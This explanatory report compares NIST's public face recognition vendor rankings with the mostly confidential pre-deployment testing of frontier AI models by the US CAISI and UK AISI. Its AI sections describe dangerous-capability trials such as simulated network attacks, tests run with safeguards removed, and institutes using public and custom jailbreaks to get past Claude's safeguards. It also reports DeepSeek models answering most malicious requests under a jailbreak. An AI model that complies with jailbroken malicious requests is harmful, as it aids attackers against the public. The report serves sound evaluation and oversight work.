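# Public vendor rankings and confidential reporting in government AI testing

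## What kinds of government AI test are there, and who can see the results?

Several governments now test artificial intelligence systems that private companies build, but they differ widely in how much of the results they publish. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a long-standing test of face recognition software and publishes the entrants' names and scores in ranked tables. A small centre inside NIST tests the most capable general-purpose AI models, often before their public release, and shares its findings mainly with the developer and other officials. The centre's counterpart in the United Kingdom publishes part of what it finds.

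### The institutions and their names

NIST, founded in 1901, is a measurement laboratory in the US Department of Commerce that supplies industry with definitions, reference methods and standards. Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT?*, a trade-press introduction to NIST's work, calls it a "non-regulatory" agency. It cannot approve or ban products. For years NIST ran its face recognition test as the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT). NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* explains that the agency then split the programme in two. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) covers software that verifies identity, and a second programme covers other processing and analysis of face images.

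The US government's testing centre for general-purpose AI has had three names. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed in the name of national security (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*). President Trump began calling AI "super intelligence" in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. By 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) was using the present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "CAISI" here means the centre under all three names. Its tasks have changed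 much less. The list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats Lutnick's almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre signs voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified tests of risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and assesses both American and "adversary" systems.

Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The British government launched it in November 2023 and placed it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It is not a regulator either. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) states that it does not aim to designate any system as "safe" and that the developer remains responsible for the decision to release. UK AISI has much more funding and staff than CAISI. ABC News'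 *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the difference at nearly sixfold in funding and more than threefold in staff.

### Two kinds of test

A vendor evaluation is a government test of competing companies' products on one task under identical conditions. FRTE is the standard example. One of its tracks tests verification, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person, as a passport gate does. Companies submit their software voluntarily. NIST runs every entry on the same large sets of face images, adjusts each entry to let impostors through at the same rate, and compares how often each turns away the right person. A company whose software does so twice in a thousand attempts ranks above one whose software does so five times.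 NIST says the aim is to help government and law enforcement agencies judge where and how to use the technology.

A pre-deployment test examines a frontier model before its public release. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. In December 2024, the American and British institutes announced a joint test of OpenAI's o1, which the British institute, UK AISI, still lists as a "pre-deployment evaluation". Testers look for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could help someone cause serious harm. In 2024, UK AISI described four methods: automated sets of questions, experts who probe the model and try to break its defences, studies of whether people do a harmful task better with the model than with a search engine, and trials in which the model acts as an agent, using tools and carrying out long plans semi-independently.

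One such trial, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines with a 32-step attack route that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. The testers start the model at the entrance to the network and record how far it gets. They often want a model without its usual safeguards, such as the refusals, filters and access limits that stop people from misusing it. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, issued in May 2026, developers "frequently" hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards, evaluators from across government may take part, and the agreements allow for work in classified settings. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that had not been released to the public.

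Governments also test frontier models after release, and CAISI usually tests Chinese models this way. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download and run it. CAISI downloaded it, ran it on rented servers and finished its assessment on 8 July, without needing an agreement with Z.ai. A test of an unreleased American model depends entirely on the developer's consent, which partly explains why the two kinds of result are handled so differently.

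### Four choices behind any reporting rule

People often talk as though results were either public or secret. An agency in fact has four decisions to make, and each can go either way without settling the others:

- whether to name the company;
- whether to rank the results;
- how much detail to give;
- who receives them: the developer, the government, selected partners or the public.

Government AI tests differ in whether their results are published and whether the models compared are named. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), released on 17 July, has a table that compares the Chinese model with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, all by name. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), released six days later, covers a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. The text names Kimi K3 and gives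 its average score of 17 out of 32 steps on "The Last Ones", but groups its American rivals together as "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", which averaged 28.5. The White House has a voluntary framework under which developers give the government early access to new models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that neither side has to release the results or even say whether a company took part.

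In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI published every model's score on each benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) and highlighted the best. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, GPT-5.5 40.7, Opus 4.8 38.1 and GLM-5.2 21.4. On a set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 came first with 70.5 and Mythos Preview second with 65.6. CAISI reported an uncertainty of nearly three points on each of those last two scores, so GPT-5.5's lead could be noise, but CAISI still highlighted its score as the best.

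CAISI combines several benchmarks into a single ranking using item response theory, a statistical method that jointly estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty. On its scale, a model that leads another by *d* points has 10^(*d*/400) times the odds of solving a given task. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds, and a 200-point lead means a little over three times.

An agency can rank vendors in a table like this and keep it inside government. In June 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, but it went on evaluating models for other agencies. An agency can also publish results without a ranking, or with only a partial one. Readers of the text on Kimi K3 learn that Moonshot trails the American companies, but not which American company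 leads. Publishing named scores on a shared test amounts to publishing a ranking, because readers can compare the scores themselves. UK AISI gave GPT-5.5 and Mythos the same set of its hardest cyber tasks, and the South Korean outlet Digital Today reported average success rates of 71.4 per cent and 68.6 per cent respectively.

Published results vary in detail, from a verdict alone to scores to the test questions themselves. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 used ExploitBench, a public test based on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser, so an outsider could repeat that test. CAISI also wrote a private set of sensitive biology questions and published how often each model answered them. The British institute said in 2024 that it would keep its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests, and that it aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results,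 with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and security-related information.

The developer nearly always receives some of the results, since one stated purpose of CAISI's agreements is to prompt voluntary improvements to the product. Federal experts outside the centre take part through a joint taskforce on AI and national security. Results may also go to selected partners, including another country's institute, as in the joint British and American tests. The public may learn the results from the agency or the developer, usually through a system card, the document a company publishes with a model to report its own tests and sometimes those of outsiders. British work has been more visible in these cards. Transformer found in July 2026 that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each listed several weaknesses that UK AISI had discovered, and none from CAISI.

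### Why a high score is not always good news

Buyers of face recognition software, travellers at passport gates and the agencies for which NIST runs its FRTE test all want few errors. Vendors do too, because they can advertise a good score. Some people object to face recognition however accurate it is, but those who buy, sell and use the software have a shared interest in accuracy, even when the results are bad. In December 2019 NIST reported on nearly 200 face recognition algorithms and found that the accuracy of most of them varied across demographic groups. This embarrassed the vendors concerned, but the remedy was a better algorithm, which is also what their customers pay for.

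Readers disagree about whether a higher score on a dangerous-capability test is good or bad. The UK AI Safety Institute wrote in 2024 that "the same beneficial capabilities", such as those in science and cyber defence, "have the potential to be misused." For example, GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes 22 seconds to complete a reverse-engineering task (working out how a program functions without its source code) that UK AISI estimated could take a human expert about 12 hours. Both a network defence company and a criminal would pay for that capability, and a minister might reasonably worry about it, so the same result could appear in a sales pitch or a threat briefing.

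American officials have treated strong hacking scores both as an achievement and as a security problem. In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It found the widest gap in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quoted Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates". Nine months later, Hindustan Times reported that the ability of models such as Mythos to carry out cyberattacks had thrown the administration's hands-off AI policy "into disarray".

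Low scores are just as hard to interpret. Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target in 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. That makes it a worse product for customers who want security work done, but it is mildly reassuring to everyone else.

Companies also respond to the results differently. A face recognition company improves its score by improving its product. An AI developer with an alarming result can train the ability out of the model, which makes it somewhat less useful to honest customers, or keep the ability and build safeguards around it. If it keeps the ability, most of the argument about safety concerns the safeguards, but the capability score describes a model without some of them. For its capability tests of July 2026, CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the versions sold to customers.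 The scores therefore show roughly what a model could do if those safeguards failed. CAISI ran separate tests with the safeguards on to see what an ordinary user could get out of a model. The public can at least tell which of those results are better, because a model should refuse malicious requests. This is only loosely true of open-weight models, because anyone who runs one on their own machines can remove the refusals.

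ABC News contrasts AI testing with car safety testing, where the US road safety agency runs crash tests and shares the data with the public. The comparison suits FRTE well, since a crash rating measures something that car buyers want. A dangerous-capability test is more like a government trial of how well different drills open safes, because the results would be useful to burglars as well as locksmiths.

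### Where the existing tests fall

The table below compares four bodies of testing on the four choices, as of November 2026. The American entries need caution because the evidence on whether CAISI still publishes is mixed. It released its two July reports on Chinese models after it was reportedly ordered to stop publishing. By November, ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but NIST's news list for that month included new guidance from the centre on preparing for incidents.

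| Tests | Does the agency name the company? | Does it rank the results? | How much detail do outsiders get? | Who receives the results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRTE | Yes | Yes | Error rates for each algorithm | Everyone |
| CAISI, US models | Sometimes, chiefly as a yardstick in reports on Chinese models | Only within those reports | Selected scores, or nothing | Developer and federal officials; the public sees a selection |
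| CAISI, Chinese models | Yes | Yes, against US models by name or as a group | Scores by benchmark, with margins of error; some questions stay private | The public, most recently in July and August 2026 |
| UK AISI | Yes, in the results it publishes | Readers can, from scores on shared tasks | Selected scores; confidential methods | Developer and government; the public sees a selection |

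## How does NIST test face recognition vendors and publish their rank?

FRTE has two main tracks, verification (1:1) and identification (1:N). Identification measures how well software can find one face among many in a database, as when a detective tries to identify a stranger from a photograph. A company may enter both tracks, and the process is similar for each. The company signs an agreement and sends its software to NIST, which runs it on photographs the company has never seen.

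NIST used to run the tests only occasionally. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reports that they have included identification since 2002. As late as 2018, NIST ran the identification track as a single exercise in three phases. It opened the verification track to continuous entry in February 2017 and the identification track in autumn 2019. A company now submits when it is ready, and NIST adds its results to a standing table.

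### What a company signs

Companies, universities and research institutes may all enter, starting with a paper form, NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021). Two people sign it, one with the authority to commit the organisation and one who knows the software in detail. They attach their business cards and post the original, because NIST does not accept scans. This version of the form, from January 2021, covers the identification track. NIST later renamed the programme but kept the same participation procedures.

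Organisations cannot take part anonymously. By signing the form, they accept that NIST will publish their results "with full attribution", and NIST commits to posting all the results it obtains online with the organisation's name. Each organisation receives its results through the two people listed on the form, but nothing in the agreement allows it to veto or delay publication. The organisation also agrees not to bring any claim connected with the test against the US government or the test's sponsors, staff and contractors.

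Under the agreement, a company can withdraw without being mentioned in the final report only until NIST receives its software. It therefore has to decide before it knows its score, and cannot withdraw unmentioned because it dislikes the result.

Once NIST publishes the results, the company may use them for its own purposes, including advertising. It must then state that the results "do not constitute an endorsement of any particular system, product, service, or company" and give the address of the test's website, where anyone who sees the advertisement can look up the full table.

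NIST promises to keep the software private. It says it will protect the software as business property, use it only for the agreed test and to rerun tests that contained errors, and give it to no third party without written permission. NIST also does not intend to release "pre-decisional" data, roughly the working figures it produces before it settles on a final result, though it warns that federal law may require it to. Competitors can see a company's error rate in the table, but the table doesn't show how the software works.

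Naming a company does not always tell the public much about it. NIST requires entrants to write from an organisational email address and to have a "non-trivial web presence" (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019, *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*). Yet Biometric Update could find no website for TrueSight Laboratories, an American company and one of the strongest newcomers of 2026 (*New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality*).

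### What NIST receives and runs

The company sends NIST a pre-compiled library, a file of machine code that other programs can call without access to its source code. It encrypts the file and signs it with a digital key whose fingerprint is on the entry form. The software does not have to be on sale, and much of it comes directly from research laboratories. A buyer who relies on a ranking therefore needs to check that NIST tested the version being sold.

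Every library must fit an interface that NIST specifies, so that the same test program can run all of them. *Still Face and Iris 1:1 Verification Application Programming Interface (API)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2023) defines the interface for the verification track. One function turns a photograph into a template, a compact block of data in the company's own secret format. Another compares two templates and returns a single similarity score. On one processor core, the typical template must take no more than 1.5 seconds to make, and the typical comparison no more than 0.1 milliseconds.

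The interface also determines how the company is named in public results. Each file name contains the provider's name and a three-digit number that starts at 000 and goes up by one with every library sent. NIST attributes the results to that name and number, so "acme_007" in a table is the eighth library Acme has sent.

NIST then works through five steps: validation, timing, full evaluation, report and publication. Validation only checks that the software gives the same outputs on NIST's computers as on the developer's. If the software crashes or runs too slowly, NIST emails the developer and asks for a repaired version. It does not post results for software that is too slow, but it reserves the right to disclose that an entry could not finish. Technical failures can therefore stay mostly private, but poor accuracy results become public. NIST is much stricter about cheating. If software tries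 to contact a server or open any other forbidden resource, NIST will stop all the organisation's tests and delete all its reports, and may make the violation public.

For its 2019 identification report, NIST used 26.6 million portrait photographs, mostly police mugshots, of 12.3 million people, along with smaller sets of webcam, side-view, and press or amateur images. NIST keeps the portrait, webcam and side-view sets private, so developers cannot train or rehearse on them. The press and amateur images came from the internet, and some developers may well have seen a few of them, but they do not know which ones NIST chose. NIST also supplies no training images, and the software is not allowed to learn from the photographs it processes during the test.

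Under NIST's current rules, a developer may send one submission every four calendar months to each of the main tracks. NIST limits submissions partly because of the cost of computing and partly because each published score reveals a little about the hidden test photographs. A company with unlimited attempts could keep adjusting its software until its score rose, without making the software work any better in an airport.

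NIST also limits how many algorithms it lists for each company. In 2019 it listed the two most recent, so a company could remove a poor result from the main page by submitting two more algorithms. That took at least eight months, and the old figures remained in NIST's archived reports. By October 2026 the summary table for verification listed one algorithm per developer, according to *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026), a page by Neurotechnology, one of the ranked vendors.

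### Two error rates and one threshold

Face recognition software can make two kinds of error when it compares photographs. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that it wrongly accepts as the same person. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between two photographs of one person that it wrongly rejects. Patrick Grother, who runs the tests at NIST, explained in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) that no single percentage can express accuracy, because both errors matter and the risk depends on the use. On a phone, a false match lets a stranger in, while a false non-match makes the owner type a code.

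A vendor can always reduce one error by allowing more of the other. The software returns a similarity score, and someone must choose the threshold *T* at which a score counts as a match:

- FMR(*T*) = impostor pairs that score *T* or higher ÷ all impostor pairs
- FNMR(*T*) = genuine pairs that score below *T* ÷ all genuine pairs

Lowering the threshold *T* rejects fewer genuine matches but accepts more false ones. Software that accepted everybody would have an FNMR of zero. If vendors chose their own thresholds, a table of FNMRs would partly rank them by how lenient they were. Their scores also have no common scale, so one company's 0.8 might correspond to another's 300.

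NIST compares FNMRs at one fixed FMR, which solves both problems because each algorithm gets its own threshold. The fixed FMR is one in a million for photographs of visa applicants matched against photographs taken at the border, and one in 100,000 for mugshots. NIST can measure rates this low because even 10,000 photographs of different people make almost 50 million impostor pairs. In the identification track, NIST similarly fixes the rate of false alarms and compares how often each algorithm misses a person who is in the database.

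### How much a rank means

A ranking can hide how much accuracy varies between types of photograph. In an invented example, vendors A and B have the same FMR. On 100,000 genuine pairs of visa photographs, A fails to match 120 and B fails to match 150. Both do much worse on 20,000 genuine pairs from self-service border kiosks, where travellers look down or away from the camera.

| Invented image set | Genuine pairs | A's misses | B's misses | First place |
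|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa photographs | 100,000 | 120 (0.12%) | 150 (0.15%) | A |
| Kiosk photographs | 20,000 | 800 (4.0%) | 700 (3.5%) | B |

The gap on visa photographs is 30 misses. If we treat all the pairs as independent, the standard error of that gap, or the typical variation due to chance, is about √(120 + 150), or 16.4. The gap is therefore about 1.8 standard errors. Two equally good algorithms would differ by at least this much, in either direction, about 7% of the time. Most statisticians would hesitate to declare a winner on this evidence, but the table still ranks one algorithm first and the other second.

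Assuming that the two vendors' errors are independent can make the uncertainty look too large or too small. A and B are tested on the same photographs, and a badly lit picture may well cause both to fail. Suppose both miss the same 100 pairs, A misses 20 that B gets right, and B misses 50 that A gets right. The shared failures don't help distinguish the vendors, so the standard error of the gap falls to √(20 + 50), or 8.4, and A's lead of 30 becomes quite convincing. On the other hand, if the same few people appear in many of the pairs, the test contains less information than its size suggests, and the uncertainty is larger. Readers can't tell which case applies from the two error rates alone.

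The order reverses on kiosk photographs, where B has 100 fewer misses than A. This lead is about 2.6 standard errors, which makes it firmer than A's lead on visa photographs. A government buying passport gates and a bank checking identity documents could therefore reasonably choose different vendors from the same report.

NIST has had to combine such mixed results into a single list. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2020) report in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 1* that from 2019 the verification homepage ordered algorithms by their average rank across several image sets, to reward broad accuracy over one good result. A and B would tie under that method, since each has one first place and one second place. Averaging ranks also ignores the size of the gaps, so a tiny lead counts as much as a large one.

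Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications* covers the October and November 2026 updates, in which four developers tied for first place on mugshots with a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 0.20 per cent, and twelve more followed at 0.21 per cent. On kiosk photographs, the Chinese company SenseTime led with 3.72 per cent, while Innovatrics, one of the four leaders on mugshots, had a rate above 4 per cent. A difference of 0.01 percentage points means 100 more wrong rejections per million genuine comparisons, which may matter to a very large border agency, though better cameras at the kiosks would matter far more.

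The rankings separate the leaders from the middle of the field. In October 2026, when visa photographs were matched against border photographs, the best developer had a false non-match rate of 0.14 per cent and the median developer 0.78 per cent. When both photographs came from border crossings, the rates were 0.28 and 4.70 per cent. A buyer could reasonably use the table just to rule out the lower half.

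The rule for listing algorithms can also change which company ranks first. In August 2026, an algorithm from the French company Idemia ranked third in one identification test, behind two from the Japanese company NEC. But Idemia ranked first by developer because that ranking used a different NEC algorithm, which had better overall results, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia PS face biometrics score high accuracy at scale*.

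Errors in the photographs can also change the rankings. For its 2019 identification report, NIST measured how often software searching a database of 12 million people, each with one recent photograph, failed to list the right person among the first 50 candidates. Microsoft's algorithm missed 0.21 per cent and NEC's 0.25 per cent. NIST then removed the cases it knew were unsuitable for a test of frontal portraits, such as side views, pictures of things other than faces and records with the wrong identity attached. NEC's rate fell to 0.08 per cent and Microsoft's to 0.09 per cent, which reversed their order. The remaining gap was about 15 searches out of roughly 155,000.

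In early 2020, NIST corrected the comparison speeds it had published for algorithms submitted between September 2019 and January 2020, because a software bug had made them look slower than they were. One vendor, Trueface, had already noticed that its published speed did not match its own measurements and had contacted NIST several times. Biometric Update's *Trueface jumps into top ten in genuine face biometric template matching time* quotes a Trueface engineer who wrote that NIST would neither confirm nor deny that the complaints had led to the correction. Publishing the results gave Trueface a specific figure to dispute, but any potential customer could also see the wrong figure until NIST corrected it.

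### The demographic report of December 2019

A company that signs the agreement also accepts results on questions it might have preferred NIST not to study. The clearest case is NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), a demographic study that embarrassed vendors. NIST ran 189 algorithms, which 99 developers had already submitted to its verification and identification tracks, on 18.3 million photographs of 8.5 million people. It compared error rates by age, sex, and race or country of birth. Biometric Update reports that the photographs came from police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings.

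False match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of ten to more than a hundred, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. On good-quality application photographs, false match rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. Women had higher false match rates than men. However, several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false match rates on East Asian faces.

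NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes the two kinds of error to different causes. False non-matches depend heavily on image quality, so a camera that under-exposes dark skin, or is not adjusted for very tall or short people, will produce more of them. False match rates differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent. The differences arise when an algorithm gives higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from one group than from another, possibly because its developer trained it on too few faces from the first group.

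The usual ranking can hide differences in error rates between groups of people. NIST sets one threshold for each algorithm, so the fixed false match rate (FMR) is an average over everybody. If the software confuses West African women more easily than Polish men, the women have a higher FMR than the average and the men a lower one. Two vendors with the same rank in the main table can therefore have quite different FMRs for the same traveller. This is a security problem for border guards looking for impostors, and it can be much worse for an innocent person whom the software mistakes for a suspect.

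NIST now regularly publishes a table showing each named algorithm's best and worst false match rates across demographic groups, the ratio between them and several measures of how far the groups differ. One of these measures is a Gini coefficient, which is zero when every group has the same error rate and rises as the rates become more unequal. Readers can sort the table to compare a vendor's unfavourable results with those of its rivals.

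The gaps were still there in September 2026. Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) found that West Africans were the worst-affected regional group for 97.3 per cent of the algorithms it analysed, women the worse-affected sex for 98.8 per cent, and people aged 65 to 99 the worst-affected age group for 98.2 per cent. These percentages show how common the pattern is but not how large the gaps are. The Gini coefficients give a better idea of their size. The median was 0.62 and the lowest 0.25, so some developers had much more even results than most of the industry.

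Accuracy and evenness did not reliably go together. SenseTime's newest algorithm, which had moved up the rankings on border and kiosk photographs, had a Gini coefficient of 0.73, worse than the median. Innovatrics' algorithm, one of four that tied for first place on mugshots, had a coefficient of 0.55. The persistence of this pattern does not show whether publishing such figures has led vendors to narrow the gaps.

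### FRTE in 2026

NIST's verification table had 451 developers in October 2026. The October and November updates brought 38 new or revised entries, 13 of them from developers who had never taken part. The lists include universities as well as companies from China, Japan, India, the United States and Europe. Many public and private customers expect a vendor to have a NIST result or make it a condition of the contract, according to Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms*. A vendor that doesn't take part may therefore lose business.

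NIST has interrupted the programme several times. It closed all four tracks to new algorithms in March 2020 because of the coronavirus pandemic. In 2025 it suspended its face and iris tests from early August until 8 September to update its computers and add photographs, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*. Testing then resumed. In the most recent pause, NIST closed only the identification track to submissions on 30 October 2026 and planned to reopen it on 30 November with new sets of photographs.

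According to Biometric Update's *NIST facial recognition identification tests reopen with new entry rules*, developers new to the identification track will first have to enter the verification track and achieve an FNMR of 2.5 per cent or less on visa photographs matched against border photographs, at an FMR of one in a million. NIST had asked for "high accuracy" in verification as early as 2019, but without specifying this threshold. The requirement is fairly lenient, since the median developer in October had a rate of 0.78 per cent. Developers who fail will not appear in the identification table, but the verification table will still list their results by name. NIST is also waiving the four-month wait for existing participants so that they can enter the updated test immediately.

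### How other NIST tests handle names

NIST applies the same naming rule to at least one of its voice tests, so face recognition companies are not the only ones it names publicly. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Speaker Recognition Sequestered Evaluation (SRSE)* (2024), which covers software that identifies people by their voices, also bars anonymous participation and commits NIST to publishing results with full attribution.

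Some tests let developers see their results and submit again before the public sees any results. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) describes one such test, for software that recognises people in video footage. This is harder than recognising them in still photographs because they may be far away, badly lit or partly hidden. Each developer could submit one algorithm in the first phase, which opened in March 2024. NIST had sent developers report cards by 1 July, and they could then submit up to two more algorithms by 3 September and receive a second report card. NIST scheduled the public report for the end of 2024 or early 2025.

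NIST had run the 2018 identification round in a similar way, giving developers technical feedback between its three phases. Staged tests like this give a company a chance to fix a weakness before NIST publishes its results. In the continuous FRTE tracks, a company with a poor result has to wait four months to try again, while that result is already on NIST's website.

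## What happens to the results when the US government tests a frontier model?

Before NIST tests a company's software in FRTE, the company must agree to let NIST publish the results. NIST has not announced a similar requirement for developers that let CAISI test their unreleased models. CAISI shares its findings with the developer and other parts of the government, and it has published full reports on only two American models, both in late 2024. It has published more about Chinese models, which it can usually test without the developer's help.

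### What the agreements provide

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, signed voluntary agreements that gave CAISI access to new models before release and allowed further tests afterwards. By 22 October, when Anthropic released an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI and UK AISI had tested it and shared their first findings with the company.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. It did not say what had changed.

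People from outside CAISI also take part in its tests. Members of TRAINS, the joint federal taskforce, regularly comment on its evaluations. When CAISI tested o1 in 2024, it also brought in specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects secret government networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian ones. These specialists read transcripts of the model's hacking attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were and what the model's strengths and weaknesses were. NSA staff were therefore reading detailed results on an American model well before the changes of 2026 gave the agency a leading role.

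The developer receives the findings and decides what to do about them. In both 2024 tests, the company saw initial results before it released the model, so it had some chance to change the product or its safeguards. In the May 2026 announcement, NIST gave the agreements three purposes: sharing information, prompting voluntary product improvements, and giving the government a clear picture of what AI can do and how the United States compares with other countries. NIST did not list informing buyers or the public as a purpose, although Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, described the work as "in the public interest".

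NIST announced the agreements without publishing their text or saying who decides whether a result becomes public, whether the developer may object or ask for changes, or how long the agency must wait before publishing. It also did not explain what officials may do if they find a serious weakness and the company releases the model anyway. NIST settles most of these points for face recognition vendors on the entry form.

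Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, reported for Reuters on 11 May that the Commerce Department had removed its page about the three agreements within a week of announcing them. The link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's website. The reason for the removal was unclear, and neither the department nor the White House immediately responded to Reuters. NIST has its own copy of the announcement, with the original date, so the terms the government had disclosed are still public.

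### The two reports on American models

CAISI's fullest public accounts of pre-deployment tests are the joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The institutes tested the upgraded Claude model in four areas: biology, cyber, software and AI development, and safeguards. They compared it with Anthropic's previous version and with two OpenAI models already available to the public, o1-preview and GPT-4o.

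US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe the procedure in their technical report (US AISI was CAISI's name at the time). Staff first ran the tests on practice tasks and checked the results by hand for faults that might make the model seem weaker than it was. They adjusted the prompts and test environments, then ran the full set. In many tests the model worked as an agent. The testers' software sent the model a description of the task and the available tools, the model proposed an action, and the software carried it out in an isolated environment and returned the output. This repeated until the model finished or ran out of steps.

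US AISI and UK AISI published the main scores in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* on 19 November 2024, four weeks after the model's release.

| Test | Institute | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | CAISI | 32.5% | 35% |
| Hacking challenges at "cybersecurity apprentice" level | UK AISI | 36% | 29% |
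| Improving a machine-learning model (100% is the best human result) | CAISI | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering | UK AISI | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning | UK AISI | 47% | 35% |

Some of these gaps are tiny. On the 40 public hacking challenges, one model solved 13 (32.5 per cent) and the other 14 (35 per cent). The standard error on each score is about seven percentage points, so a different selection of 40 challenges could easily have reversed the order.

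In biology, CAISI used multiple-choice questions about practical research tasks, such as interpreting DNA sequences or reading tables in scientific papers. The model did significantly worse than human experts on most of them. But when CAISI gave the model software tools for working with DNA and protein sequences, it beat both the comparison models and the experts on questions about those sequences. UK AISI also tested the model's biology skills but withheld its findings "at this time", without giving a reason.

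The safeguard results were the least flattering to Anthropic. A jailbreak is a way of wording or disguising a request so that a model answers something it should refuse. CAISI tried publicly available jailbreaks and got past the safeguards in most cases. UK AISI used both public jailbreaks and its own, and routinely got past the safeguards. Both institutes noted that researchers had found similar weaknesses in other companies' systems, and both named Anthropic in their published results.

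The December report on o1, also by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), covers cyber, biology and software development but has no section on safeguards. Its biology section contains only American results. CAISI gave each model ten attempts at each of the same 40 hacking challenges and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. o1 solved 18 (45 per cent) and the best comparison model solved 14 (35 per cent). The average success rates for a single attempt were closer, at 35 per cent for o1 and 30 per cent for the comparison model.

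UK AISI's results for o1 were less striking. The model solved 79 per cent of tasks for a "technical non-expert", against 90 per cent for the best comparison model, and both solved 46 per cent at apprentice level. The institutes tested a version that lacked some of the protections planned for the public release. It also had such trouble using tools that the testers had to add ways for it to recover from errors.

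The o1 report uses the four models from the Claude report for comparison, but the scores in the two reports don't match. In November none of the four scored above 36 per cent on UK AISI's apprentice-level tasks, while in December the best of them scored 46 per cent. UK AISI described the set of 47 challenges the same way both times, so the difference probably comes from how it ran or scored the tests.

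The institutes warned in both reports that the figures "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities". One reason was that a model often does better with more attempts, and the institutes mostly did not adjust for what each attempt cost. Another was that they had tuned their agent software to work well with the Claude models. They did this partly on purpose, because in a risk assessment it is worse to underestimate the new model than its rivals, but the tuning biases the scores for a customer choosing between products.

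CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but NIST's list of CAISI publications, which it maintained up to June 2026, includes no full report on an American model after these two. If nearly all of the 40 concerned American models, the public has full reports on about one in twenty. The share is uncertain because CAISI's total also includes tests after release and NIST did not list the models. A few findings may reach the public through developers' system cards, though Transformer found none credited to CAISI in the cards it checked.

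### Named comparisons with Chinese models

CAISI has been much less cautious about comparing models when one of them is Chinese. Its September 2025 report on DeepSeek covered safeguards and political content as well as software and cyber tests, on which the American models led. According to NIST (2025), DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, while the American models answered 8 per cent. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. CAISI said this mattered to buyers because downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January.

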